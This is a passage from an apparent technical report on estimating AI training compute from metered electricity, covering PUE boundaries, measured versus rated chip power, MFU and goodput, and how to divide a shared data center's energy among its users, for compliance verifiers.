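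PUE also rises when a site is partly empty, because some of its cooling and power equipment uses about the same electricity however many servers are running. In the 100 MW example, cooling and losses take 16.7 MW. If half of that is fixed and the rest is proportional to the IT load, halving the IT load reduces cooling and losses only to 12.5 MW, and PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.30.

The effect is strongest at new sites. The Commission's consultants found some extreme values from data centers that had been open only a few months. They suggest that operators had already started the cooling and charged the UPS batteries while the halls held little or no IT equipment. This matters for AI because a developer may start training in the first finished hall while builders are still working on the next.

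An idle server's electricity counts as IT energy, so a data center can have a low PUE even when its servers are doing nothing useful. Switching off idle servers saves electricity but can raise PUE.

### Design, annual, fleet-average and marketing figures

A design PUE is a forecast. The 2026 standard gives examples of how to calculate one, and the EU will accept forecasts in its new rating scheme for data centers. According to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), operators of unopened sites may submit the values they plan or expect to reach after two calendar years of operation, but they must submit actual data from the first year of operation. A forecast for a site's third year could be well below its actual PUE in the first few months.

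An annual PUE comes from metered energy at one site, which makes it the most useful of the published figures. Large companies often publish a fleet average instead. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a post on the website of energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, compares such averages for the largest data-center operators. The figures come from the companies' reports, news releases and blog posts. (Amazon Web Services, one of the companies, paid for the research, but the researchers say they kept full editorial control.)

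An accurate fleet-average PUE can still be wrong for a particular site. If nine sites have a PUE of 1.10 and a tenth has a PUE of 1.30, all with equal IT loads, the fleet average is 1.12. Using that average to estimate the tenth site's IT energy from its total electricity use would overstate the IT energy by 16%.

Marketing figures are harder to interpret because a company may not say what kind of PUE it is quoting. The number could be a forecast, the result from the company's best site, or a partial PUE, which covers only one zone of a data center and may leave out equipment elsewhere that serves that zone. Without a metering point and dates, an analyst can't tell whether the number applies to the site and period in question.

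### How liquid cooling moves energy across the boundary

The fans that blow air over the chips in an air-cooled server run on the server's own power supply, so their electricity counts as IT energy. Liquid cooling replaces most of this airflow with pumped coolant. The pumps' electricity counts as facility overhead if they belong to the building's cooling system, but as IT energy if they sit inside the server and share its power supply.

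The next table shows the effect for one server with eight H100s. The air-cooled version draws 8.4 kW, the maximum measured at Brookhaven. The fan and pump power figures are assumed. Power for other cooling and losses is also assumed to stay the same, though it would probably fall in practice.

| | Air cooling | Liquid cooling, pumps in the building | Liquid cooling, pumps in the server |
|---|---|---|---|
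| Chips and other electronics | 7.2 kW | 7.2 kW | 7.2 kW |
| Server fans | 1.2 kW | 0.2 kW | 0.2 kW |
| Pumps | none | 0.2 kW | 0.2 kW |
| Other cooling and losses | 1.68 kW | 1.68 kW | 1.68 kW |
| Total | 10.08 kW | 9.28 kW | 9.28 kW |
| Counted as IT | 8.4 kW | 7.4 kW | 7.6 kW |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The chips do the same work in all three cases. Liquid cooling cuts total electricity use by 8%, yet PUE goes up because the fans' electricity had been part of the IT load. Moving the pumps into the server then lowers PUE without saving any electricity.

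Even air-cooled sites don't always count the same equipment as IT energy. The Green Grid's most detailed category excludes rack-mounted fans, according to Trellis, while a meter at the UPS output would normally include them.

The change in PUE causes an error only if the figure for server power uses a different boundary. Suppose an analyst combines the liquid-cooled site's correct PUE of 1.25 with the air-cooled figure of 1.05 kW per H100. The liquid-cooled server draws only 0.925 kW per H100, so the estimate of accelerator time would be 12% too low.

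### What published surveys show

The American averages that Epoch AI uses for 2023, 1.14 for AI sites and 1.43 overall, come from a report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. To estimate the PUE of AI sites in other years, Epoch AI subtracts the same difference, 0.29, from the overall average for that year. This method would break down if the overall average fell to 1.29, because it would give AI sites a PUE of 1, which would mean that no electricity was used for cooling or lost.

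The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, assumed an average PUE of 1.3 for generative AI systems and about 1.6 for data centers worldwide (Bizo, 2025, *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster*). The 1.3 is a modeling assumption based on AI systems being mostly in new, efficient buildings, so it doesn't contradict the American figure of 1.14. Still, using 1.14 instead of 1.3 raises inferred IT energy by 14%.

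The company's newest survey, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), reports a slightly lower global average of 1.52, from 644 answers. The average for respondents' largest sites was 1.45, and 23% of respondents worked at a site below 1.3. Operators reported these figures themselves, and older buildings count heavily in the 1.52 average, since 27% of respondents worked in data centers more than 15 years old. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports a lower average of 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. This weighted average is more relevant to a large AI site, but it is probably still too high.

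#### Results and data quality in the EU

European data show the same pattern by size. In the first round of mandatory reporting, which covered 2023, the average PUE was also 1.36, weighted by energy use. Sites with 0.5 to 1 MW of installed IT power averaged 1.64, while those above 10 MW averaged 1.21. Colocation sites, which rent space to other companies, averaged 1.43, compared with 1.31 for data centers that companies run for themselves. The consultants suggest that colocation operators often have to keep spare capacity and cool the whole building to suit their most demanding customer.

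Only 770 data centers reported, about 35% of the estimated total, and the analysis had no usable data from six member states. The consultants judged 86.1% of the PUE values reliable. Most of the others were missing or unrealistically high. Other fields were less reliable. For example, only 68.7% of sites had a plausible figure for full-load hours, the hours a site would need at full power to use its reported energy. Some figures were above 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

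These checks catch impossible or unlikely numbers but miss false ones that are plausible. The consultants recommended reviewing any PUE below 1.05 or above 2.50, so a report of 1.40 for a site with a true PUE of 1.15 would not trigger a review.

Site-level PUE figures should become easier to find under the EU's new rating scheme, which would give each site a label showing its PUE and a grade. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026), the first labels are due by 15 August 2027 if the European Parliament and the Council don't object to the regulation during a two-month review. A site would get an A for a PUE of 1.15 or less and a G for one above 1.9, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). But InfoCom reports that the scheme won't publish each site's total electricity use, so an outsider would still have to get that figure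 elsewhere to estimate compute.

### How much PUE changes the compute estimate

The table applies the published averages to the 100 MW example, in which the site uses 216 GWh over 90 days. All other inputs stay the same.

| PUE | Where the figure comes from | IT energy | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Physical minimum | 216 GWh | 2.93×10^26 FLOPs |
| 1.14 | Specialized AI sites in the US, 2023 | 189 GWh | 2.57×10^26 FLOPs |
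| 1.21 | EU sites above 10 MW, 2023 | 179 GWh | 2.42×10^26 FLOPs |
| 1.30 | Bizo's assumption for generative AI | 166 GWh | 2.25×10^26 FLOPs |
| 1.43 | All US data centers, 2023 | 151 GWh | 2.05×10^26 FLOPs |
| 1.52 | Uptime Institute survey, 2026 | 142 GWh | 1.93×10^26 FLOPs |

Using the average PUE for AI sites instead of the general American average raises inferred IT energy by 25%, as large an effect as changing MFU from 40% to 50%. This error is mostly avoidable, because an analyst who knows that a site is new and built for AI has no reason to use the general average. For such a site, a PUE of 1.10 to 1.30 is reasonable, and using either end of that range instead of 1.20 changes the estimate by less than 10%.

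PUE is therefore a secondary source of error for the sites that matter most. It is less certain at small, old or half-empty sites, but a 1 MW site would need about a year to reach even the EU threshold. The estimate for the 100 MW site would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs only at a PUE above 2.9, and the Commission's consultants describe values near 2.9 as rare.

An operator that wants a good efficiency grade has a reason to understate PUE, which makes the compute estimate too high. One that wants to hide computation has a reason to overstate it, which makes the estimate too low. If the 100 MW site had a true PUE of 1.14 and its operator reported 1.43, about 18 MW of server power would be counted as cooling and losses, enough to run about 17,000 H100s.

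A verifier can avoid this problem by setting PUE to 1 when calculating a ceiling on IT energy. IT equipment can't use more electricity than the whole facility, so the ceiling holds whatever PUE the operator reports, provided that the facility reading includes on-site generation. It overstates IT energy by 14% if the true PUE is 1.14 and by 43% if it is 1.43. To calculate a floor, the verifier would instead use the highest plausible PUE.

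### Settling a doubtful value

An auditor should ask for the two energy totals behind a PUE, in kilowatt-hours, measured over the dates of the training run. The auditor also needs a wiring diagram that shows where each meter sits and which equipment it covers.

If the operator has no trustworthy total for IT energy, metering the UPS outputs is probably the cheapest solution, because a site has far fewer UPSs than servers. The readings would include some distribution losses, but these added only 3% in the earlier example. The auditor would still have to check that no servers draw power from a circuit that bypasses the UPSs.

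The alternative is to meter the cooling equipment and conversion losses and subtract them from the facility total. At a PUE of 1.14, cooling and losses make up only 12% of the site's electricity, so a 10% error in measuring them changes the IT energy estimate by 1.4%. This also suits a verifier who suspects hidden servers, because any electricity the operator can't trace to cooling or losses counts as IT energy.

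## How chip power and utilization change the estimate

After PUE, the conversion uses server power per accelerator and MFU. Both depend on what the chips were doing, and MFU can change the estimate far more than PUE does.

### Rated power and measured power

Builders use a chip's rated power, which is its maximum draw, to size the wiring. Mytton, in *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, says that treating this maximum as the actual draw is a common error. He cites a rule of thumb of 75% of rated power but warns that the range around it is wide.

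The 100 MW example uses about 8.4 kW for each eight-H100 server, the maximum that Latif and colleagues measured during training on their server at Brookhaven. The server is rated at 10.2 kW, but even a stress test that loaded the GPUs, processors and memory together drew a median of only 8.43 kW. The training maximum is a little high for an average, since training a 13-billion-parameter language model drew a median of 7.92 kW. Using that median would raise the example's estimate from 2.4×10^26 to 2.6×10^26 FLOPs.

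The laboratory also trained the image classifier ResNet-152 twice. Both runs made 200 passes through the same 50,000 images and differed only in batch size, the number of images processed before each model update.

| Batch size | Median server power | Duration | Energy | GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.68 kW | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh | 36% |
| 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh | 77% |

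The larger batch raised power by a third but cut energy use to a quarter. Both runs needed the same number of model FLOPs, so an analyst who applied the same ratio of energy to FLOPs to both would estimate four times as much computation for the slower run. MFU was far below 1% in both runs, even though the server drew about half its rated power or more. A small image classifier is an extreme case, but language model training can also draw a lot of power at low MFU.

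### A statistical model of server power

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* combines the Brookhaven data with readings that the company Sustainable Metal Cloud submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The dataset has 116,646 power readings from nine workloads, which ran on between 1 and 64 servers. For language models, the preferred formula is:

server power = 1.86 kW + 6.89 kW × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

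Here 1.86 kW is the idle draw, x is the number of model FLOPs one server performs per training step, and log is the base-10 logarithm. For image models, 6.28 kW replaces 6.89 kW.

The formula's average error was about 11% on the workloads used to fit it and 5.4% on four other runs. For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days, the formula predicts 7.3 kW per server and 49 GWh in total, compared with 68 GWh at rated power. An analyst who started from a meter reading of 49 GWh and assumed rated power would therefore underestimate both accelerator-hours and FLOPs by 28%.

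The formula is much less useful in reverse, because an analyst can infer almost nothing about x from a server's power. If x grows tenfold, from 10^17 to 10^18, predicted power rises only 1%, from 7.16 to 7.23 kW, which is much less than the model's error. The analyst would also need to know how long each step took, because x is the amount of work in one step.

The data have limits too. The researchers left the small-batch ResNet run out of the final fit because its GPUs seemed to spend much of their time waiting for memory. The formula therefore describes well-tuned jobs, and a verifier can't assume that a job is well tuned. The largest run used 512 GPUs, all H100s.

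### Newer chips and power limits

The gap between rated and actual power persists in the Blackwell generation. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, B200 and B300 GPUs drew between 36% and 97% of their rated power, depending on the workload. In training, they drew 92% to 93% with a large image transformer but only 46% to 58% with a smaller ResNet. The transformer ran as a few large matrix multiplications, while the ResNet ran as many small tasks with idle gaps between them.

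Operators may also limit power deliberately. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150 MW site for 83,000 GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 systems. Each GPU can draw up to 1,200 W, but the planners set a limit of 960 W (80%). Lowering a chip's power limit reduces its speed by a smaller percentage than its power, so a larger number of slower chips does more work with the same electricity.

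The site's power capacity is about 1.8 kW per GPU, almost twice the GPU's own power limit, because the site also has to power processors, networking, storage and cooling. An analyst who divided site power by the GPU limit alone would estimate nearly twice as many GPUs as Meta installed.

### Why chips draw power without doing useful work

GPUs in a large cluster regularly exchange results, and many of them wait during the exchange. One of the Sustainable Metal Cloud workloads, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, shows the cost. Going from 8 servers to 64 cut the time to roughly a third but more than doubled the energy. Average power per server fell by only about a quarter. (The batch size also changed, so the two runs may not have needed exactly the same number of operations.)

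MLCommons (2025), the consortium that runs MLPerf, reports the same pattern across its power benchmarks and attributes it to extra communication and lower utilization of each accelerator. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) finds that the problem worsens with both newer chips and larger clusters. Splitting a model into stages adds idle time, because later stages must wait for earlier ones to finish. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this idle time at 15% to 25% for a model split into four stages.

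A simple mistake sometimes causes low utilization. At NVIDIA, Pedersen and colleagues traced poor performance on 256 H100s to a debugging option left on, which made the GPUs wait for extra checks every time they communicated. Turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

Failures waste energy because the cluster has to restart and may also have to repeat work done since the last checkpoint. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for a run of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The run used 6,144 GPUs in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, lasted 21.9 days and recovered from interruptions 103 times. Training typically resumed within 10 minutes but took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed.

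Recomputation also uses energy without raising MFU. Beam's pretraining needed none, but a later stage with long inputs repeated the whole forward pass.

### MFU in recent training runs

EPRI gives 30% to 40% as typical utilization for AI training, and the 100 MW example assumes 40%. Published values from 2025 and 2026 vary much more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56% on H100s. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 production jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in late summer 2025.

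Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion for each token. Only the parameters in use count toward model FLOPs, but the GPUs still have to store all the experts and send tokens between them. This helps explain why these models often have a low MFU.

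| Training run | Hardware | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | H100 | 56% |
| 608 NVIDIA jobs, average | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% |
| Nine of those jobs, the largest | 5,888 H100s | 14% |
| Mixture-of-experts model at NVIDIA | 288 H100s | 18% |
| Beam, pretraining at steady speed | 6,144 GB300 GPUs | 21% |
| Beam, pretraining with restart slowdowns | 6,144 GB300 GPUs | 18% |
| Beam, 32,000-token inputs | GB300 GPUs | 13.7% |
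| Beam, 512,000-token inputs | GB300 GPUs | 7.7% |

Other kinds of model can fall lower still. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.4% for a model that ranks recommendations.

The two long-input values for Beam are probably too low. Reflection AI doesn't count the operations that compare tokens with one another, which were about 2% of the total in pretraining but make up a larger share when inputs are longer.

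Even an operator's own MFU figure can be badly wrong. The software for the 288-GPU job in the table originally calculated 54% because it counted the experts as working with 2,048 numbers per token, when they actually worked with a compressed set of 512. Correcting the error lowered MFU to 18%. If the operator had used the same software to declare its training compute, it would have unintentionally declared about three times the true amount.

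#### Utilization over the whole run

MFU usually excludes time lost to failures, but a meter keeps recording during that time. A second measure, goodput, covers the loss. It is the share of the run's total time spent on work that the final model kept. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines the two:

hardware compute used = model FLOPs ÷ (MFU × goodput)

Hardware compute here means what the chips could have done at peak speed while they were reserved. Beam's pretraining had a goodput of 77%, so its utilization over the whole period was 0.18 × 0.77, or about 14%. An estimate from the model's size and training data is similar. At six operations per active parameter per token, 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens come to 3.3×10^24 FLOPs, which is 13% of what the GPUs could have done in 21.9 days. The cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of those days.

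A utilization of 14% would reduce the estimate for the 100 MW site to about 0.85×10^26 FLOPs, below California's threshold. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because GPUs draw less power during a restart, so the same energy would cover more GPU time. Still, assuming 40% utilization for a mixture-of-experts run could make the estimate two to three times too high.

#### Reinforcement learning

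In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing time can go to generating the attempts. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of this work. Between 80% and 84% of them generated text, or 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs for every one that updated the model.

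A GPU that generates text often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating. Each fetch can serve many requests, so the number of simultaneous requests affects the GPU's output much more than its power draw. *The 1/W Law* (2026) uses a curve fitted to H100 measurements, on which power rises from 43% of the GPU's rating when idle to 86% when busy. On that curve, going from 64 to 256 simultaneous requests raises power from 80% to 85% of the rating, while output could increase up to fourfold.

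Reflection AI's table of MFU values covers only the training stages before reinforcement learning, so an outsider would have to guess the utilization during reinforcement learning. The guess matters because California's law counts the operations used in that stage.

### Operations per joule by chip and format

The next table shows each chip's peak speed divided by its rated power, in trillions of operations per joule. The figures cover the GPU alone, not the rest of the server or the building. Pedersen and colleagues calculate the H100 and GB200 speeds from the chips' designs and check them against NVIDIA's specifications. The B200 speed comes from EPRI's comparison with the H100.

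| GPU | Rated power | BF16 peak | BF16 per joule | FP8 per joule | FP4 per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 312 TFLOP/s | 0.78 | not supported | not supported |
| H100 | 700 W | 989 TFLOP/s | 1.41 | 2.83 | not supported |
| B200 | 1,000 W | about 2,250 TFLOP/s | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.33 |

In BF16, efficiency rose by about 80% from the A100 to the H100 and by another 60% to the B200. The later B300 is rated at 1,100 W, and Reflection AI uses a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s for the version in its cluster. If both figures apply to the same version, the B300 is slightly less efficient in BF16 than the B200.

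Over the longer term, EPRI finds that chip efficiency has improved by 26% to 40% a year. An analyst using a ratio from chips two years older than those at the site would underestimate compute by a third to a half.

Ratios based on rated power, like those in the table, leave out some factors that matter to an operator. The table gives the GB200 an advantage of only about 50% over the H100 in performance per watt, whereas Ardestani and colleagues say it delivers twice as much, partly because of faster connections between chips.

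Lower-precision formats also give a smaller speedup in practice than in theory. With large matrices on a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured FP8 at about 1.8 times the speed of BF16 and FP4 at 3.4 times, compared with theoretical speedups of 2 and 4. The gain can disappear in a full training run. One NVIDIA run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs normally used a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16. When the engineers switched it to BF16 alone to look for faults, operations per second stayed roughly the same. MFU rose only because it is calculated relative to peak speed, which is lower for BF16.

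An analyst therefore can't multiply an MFU measured in BF16 by an FP4 peak. For that NVIDIA run, doing so would have greatly overestimated the FLOPs.

Even in BF16, an H100 can't sustain its published peak for long. During a sustained matrix multiplication, Pedersen and colleagues saw an H100's clock average 1,352 MHz, well below the 1,830 MHz that the published peak assumes. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve in practice. Its training speed of 558 TFLOP/s is 56% of the published peak but 70% of the achievable one. An analyst can use either percentage with its matching peak, but multiplying the published peak by 70% would make the compute estimate 24% too high.

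### Errors from assuming the wrong chip or format

The table shows the ratio of estimated to true compute when one assumption is wrong and the others are right. A value of 2 means the estimate is twice the true compute.

| The analyst assumes | The site actually has | Estimate ÷ true compute |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 10.2 kW per server | H100s at 7.3 kW per server | 0.72 |
| H100s in BF16 | B200s in BF16 | 0.63 |
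| H100s in BF16 | A100s in BF16 | 1.8 |
| B200s in BF16 | B200s in FP8, at the same MFU | 0.5 |
| B200s in FP4 | B200s in BF16, at the same MFU | 4 |
| 40% MFU | 20% MFU | 2 |

Confusing closely related chips can cause even larger errors. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) lists AMD's MI308X as identical to the MI300X except in peak compute, which is 233 TFLOP/s instead of 1,307. An analyst who mistook one for the other could be wrong by a factor of 5.6, and could not detect the mistake from the chips' power ratings.

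Errors in the assumed chip and utilization can multiply or cancel. If the analyst assumes H100s at 40% MFU and the site has B200s at 20%, the estimate is only about 26% too high, because the two errors happen to partly offset each other. Measuring electricity use more accurately wouldn't reveal either error.

### Facts that narrow the range

The estimate starts with the exact chip model, including its version and any power limit, because these determine the chip's peak speed and likely power draw. A verifier could check them by inspecting a sample of servers.

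The verifier needs to know the share of operations done in each number format. The peak speed for a mixture is lower than a simple average of the formats' peaks, because the slower operations take up more of the time. If an H100 does half its operations in BF16 (989 TFLOP/s) and half in FP8 (1,979 TFLOP/s), its combined peak is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 989 + 0.5 ÷ 1,979), or about 1,320 TFLOP/s, compared with a simple average of 1,484.

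Utilization is harder to verify. The verifier could ask for the numbers of active parameters and tokens and the dates of the run, then calculate MFU × goodput. But those facts already give the training compute, so electricity use would only help check whether the operator's account is plausible.

Chip counters can be used to estimate utilization without knowing the model. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of time an NVIDIA GPU's matrix units are active by the GPU's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. In controlled tests, the result was usually within a few percentage points of true utilization. Across the 608 production jobs, it differed from reported MFU by 6.2 percentage points on average, partly because some of the reported values were wrong. The counters include recomputation, so the result is closer to HFU than to MFU. A verifier would also need some protection against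 tampering.

Average server power is the easiest of these inputs to measure. The operator could run the declared job while the verifier meters a few racks for several hours, long enough to include pauses for communication and checkpoints. The choice of meter affects the result, since Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks were consistently too high. Meta corrects them with sensors on the electrical panels that feed several racks.

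## Dividing a shared site's electricity among its users

In the 100 MW example, one training run used all of the site's electricity. At a real site, the meter may also cover other tenants, customers' requests, experiments, fine-tuning, failed runs and idle machines. A single run may also use several sites, each with its own meter and mix of users. Any error in the run's estimated share of the electricity causes a proportional error in the compute estimate.

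Sources differ on how common mixed sites are. According to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), most AI training and inference (running a finished model for users) happens in mixed-use facilities. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) says operators commonly build a data center for either training or inference. Both could be true, since a company may build a dedicated site for its largest training runs and run smaller jobs wherever it has free chips.

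### Four ways to divide the energy

| Method | Idle machines | Cooling and losses | Whose records the analyst must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-meter for each hall or tenant | Each tenant's reading includes its own | Mostly outside the reading | The meter's owner, often a landlord |
| Shares of chip-hours | All users share them in proportion to chip-hours | Same | Whoever logs the chip-hours |
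| Scheduler records joined to server power | Reserved machines count toward the job; the rest need a separate rule | Need a separate rule | The operator, for both sets of records |
| Subtraction of known loads | Count toward the run unless the analyst subtracts them | Same | The operator and every other user |

Sub-meters are the simplest solution. If a developer rents a whole hall, meters on that hall's power distribution units give its IT energy. The landlord's readings are fairly good evidence when rent depends on them, because the tenant will object to a reading that is too high and the landlord loses money on one that is too low. But a sub-meter can't separate a tenant's jobs from one another, so if a developer trains models and serves customers in the same hall, estimating the training energy requires another method as well.

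Dividing by chip-hours assigns 40% of the energy to a run that used 40% of the chip-hours. This assumes that every chip-hour uses the same amount of electricity, but the Brookhaven server drew 7.92 kW for a language model and only 4.68 kW for the small-batch image classifier. If a site split its chip-hours equally between two such jobs, the language model would use 63% of the energy, but this method would assign it only 50%, which is about 20% too low.

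Using this method to estimate compute is also circular. The electricity formula converts energy into accelerator-hours, but the analyst needs accelerator-hours to calculate the energy. An analyst who trusts the log can estimate compute directly by multiplying its hours by peak speed and MFU, and use the meter only to check that the site's total is plausible.

A scheduler is software that assigns jobs to servers and logs when each job starts and stops. Combining that log with power readings gives the energy each job used. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) presents a suitable dataset, with a table of jobs and a power reading every second for each component.

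*Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes a working system on a research cluster with 13 compute servers. Metered power distribution units record each machine's total energy, and readings from inside the machine show how much the processors and GPUs used. The system divides the remainder among the jobs according to how long they ran. The researchers tested it on jobs that had a machine to themselves, since the estimate for such a job should match the machine's metered total. The estimates were too low mainly for the first job after a long idle period, because the software's measure of GPU activity missed short bursts.

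Job records usually add up to less than the site meter shows, even when everyone is honest. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) compares job records from Sierra, an American supercomputer, with readings from wall meters that each covered 360 servers. It reports losses of 15% in power supplies and elsewhere, plus about 15 W per server for network switches, excluding the top-level ones. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (2024) describes a study of job power that omitted cooling, storage and communication because the researchers found them hard to assign to individual jobs.

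*EfiMon* (2024) reports that Slurm, the most popular scheduler, can't separate the electricity use of jobs that share a server because it relies on meters that cover the whole machine. Large training runs normally use whole servers, so this mostly affects small jobs and inference.

A verifier can check whether the energy attributed to jobs, idle machines and losses adds up to the reading of an independent meter. The verifier would find missing energy this way, but would not detect an operator who logged part of a training run as customer inference, because the total would be unchanged.

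### Idle machines

Vercellino and colleagues provide figures for how much idle machines matter. They measured the power of training and fine-tuning jobs on servers with four H100s each, then simulated a year at a site with about 2,840 such servers and 10 MW of IT capacity. They based the pattern of jobs mainly on records from an AI laboratory in Shanghai. An idle server drew 420 W in the simulation, and the results imply an average of about 2.5 kW for a busy one. The last column below follows from those figures.

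| Servers in use, on average | Average IT power | Share used by idle servers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 40% |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 20% |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 10% |
| 80% | 5.91 MW | 4% |

Suppose one run keeps a tenth of the servers busy all year, and those servers draw about 0.71 MW. At a site with 20% of its servers in use, the run accounts for half of the busy server-hours. Dividing the site's electricity in proportion to chip-hours therefore assigns the run half of it, or 1.19 MW, which is about two thirds more than its servers draw. At a site with 80% in use, the same method assigns it 0.74 MW, which is 4% too much.

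Real idle shares may be higher because the 420 W figure covers only processors and GPUs. The Brookhaven server, including its fans and other parts, drew 1.86 kW when idle, more than twice as much per H100. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts a facility's idle power at 20% to 25% of its power near full use, compared with about 16% in the simulation.

Whether a job should carry a share of this idle power depends on the purpose. *FaasMeter* (2024), which describes a system for measuring the energy of small cloud programs, divides idle power evenly among the programs active at the time. It recommends including that share when setting prices, to give the provider a reason to keep fewer machines idle, but excluding it when a programmer wants to make code more efficient. A compute estimate should also exclude it, unless the run had reserved the idle machines, because the formula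 would otherwise count electricity drawn by other users' idle servers as training compute.

### Cooling

The usual rule divides cooling energy among tenants in proportion to their IT energy. The formula in *An Allocation Model for Attributing Emissions in Multi-tenant Cloud Data Centers* (2023) assigns 30% of the cooling energy to a tenant whose servers and network equipment use 30% of the IT energy. This amounts to applying the same PUE to every tenant.

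In *A New Perspective on Energy Accounting in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, Islam and Ren argue that proportional and equal splits can both be unfair, because they may charge two equivalent tenants different amounts. They propose a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. For each tenant, it averages the energy that tenant would have added on arrival across every order in which the tenants could have arrived.

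Suppose tenant A uses 60 MW of IT power and tenant B uses 20 MW. Cooling and losses take a fixed 8 MW plus 0.1 MW for each megawatt of IT power, for a total of 16 MW. Splitting this overhead in proportion to IT power assigns 12 MW to A and 4 MW to B. The Shapley value splits the fixed part equally, so it assigns 10 MW to A and 6 MW to B.

Such a calculation requires knowing what the site would have used without each tenant, which nobody observes in normal operation. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (2026) describes the same difficulty for requests that a GPU processes together, and solves it by replaying different combinations of requests and measuring each combination. A landlord can't easily do that with tenants. Heat also passes through walls, and *Real-Time Cooling Power Attribution for Co-Located Data Center Rooms* reports transfers of up to 9% of server load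 between rooms at different temperatures.

An analyst estimating compute can avoid most of these problems by metering each tenant's IT load, since the formula removes cooling anyway. The analyst needs to divide the cooling among tenants only when starting from facility energy, as in most estimates made by subtraction.

### How subtraction magnifies errors

With subtraction, the analyst removes every load of known size from the site's total electricity use and assigns the rest to the training run. This method requires no records of the run, which is useful when the developer is under suspicion. But all the errors in the figures for the other loads carry over into the estimate for the run.

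Suppose a run uses 30% of a site's energy and the analyst knows the other 70% to within 10%. The error is 7% of the site's total. Since the run is only 30% of the total, its energy is uncertain by 7 ÷ 30, or about 23%. In general:

error in the run's energy = error in the other loads × (1 − run's share) ÷ run's share

| Run's share of site energy | Error as a share of the site's total | Error in the run's energy |
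|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 7% | 23% |
| 10% | 9% | 90% |

At the 100 MW site, which used 216 GWh, the 30% run would have used between 50 and 80 GWh. Under the example's other assumptions, that corresponds to 0.56×10^26 to 0.90×10^26 FLOPs. The whole range is above the EU threshold and below California's, so the reading is still useful.

The 10% run would have used 2 to 41 GWh, or 0.24×10^25 to 4.6×10^25 FLOPs, so the analyst couldn't tell whether it had passed the EU threshold. At this share, a 0.5% error in the site meter would add another 5% to the run's uncertainty.

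The error shrinks if the other loads are separate and their errors are independent. If the 70% consisted of seven equal loads, each known to within 10%, the errors would partly cancel and the run's uncertainty would typically be about 9% instead of 23%. The errors wouldn't cancel if one mistake, such as a wrong PUE, affected every load, or if a dishonest operator exaggerated all seven.

#### When training and inference share GPUs

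Knowing the other loads to within 10% is harder if they change whenever the run does. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) simulates a site where training jobs and customer requests share the same GPUs. The simulation used records of 98,000 jobs from a computing center at MIT and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's cloud. It gave requests priority, and queued jobs took whatever GPUs were left.

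The simulated site's power was often steadier than that of a site with only jobs or only requests, because waiting jobs ran when customer demand fell. Customer demand tended to rise from midday into the evening while job activity declined, so the total varied less over the day than either part. Estimating the amount of inference from the daily swing in site power would therefore give too low a figure.

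The energies of the two kinds of work still add up to the total, but separating them would take more than the total, and good job records would be enough. The simulation is limited evidence about frontier training because its jobs came from an academic center and the researchers scaled their power from V100s to H100s with one constant factor. When a training run needs thousands of GPUs working in step, the operator also can't easily lend some of them to customers for a few minutes.

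### Runs that span several sites

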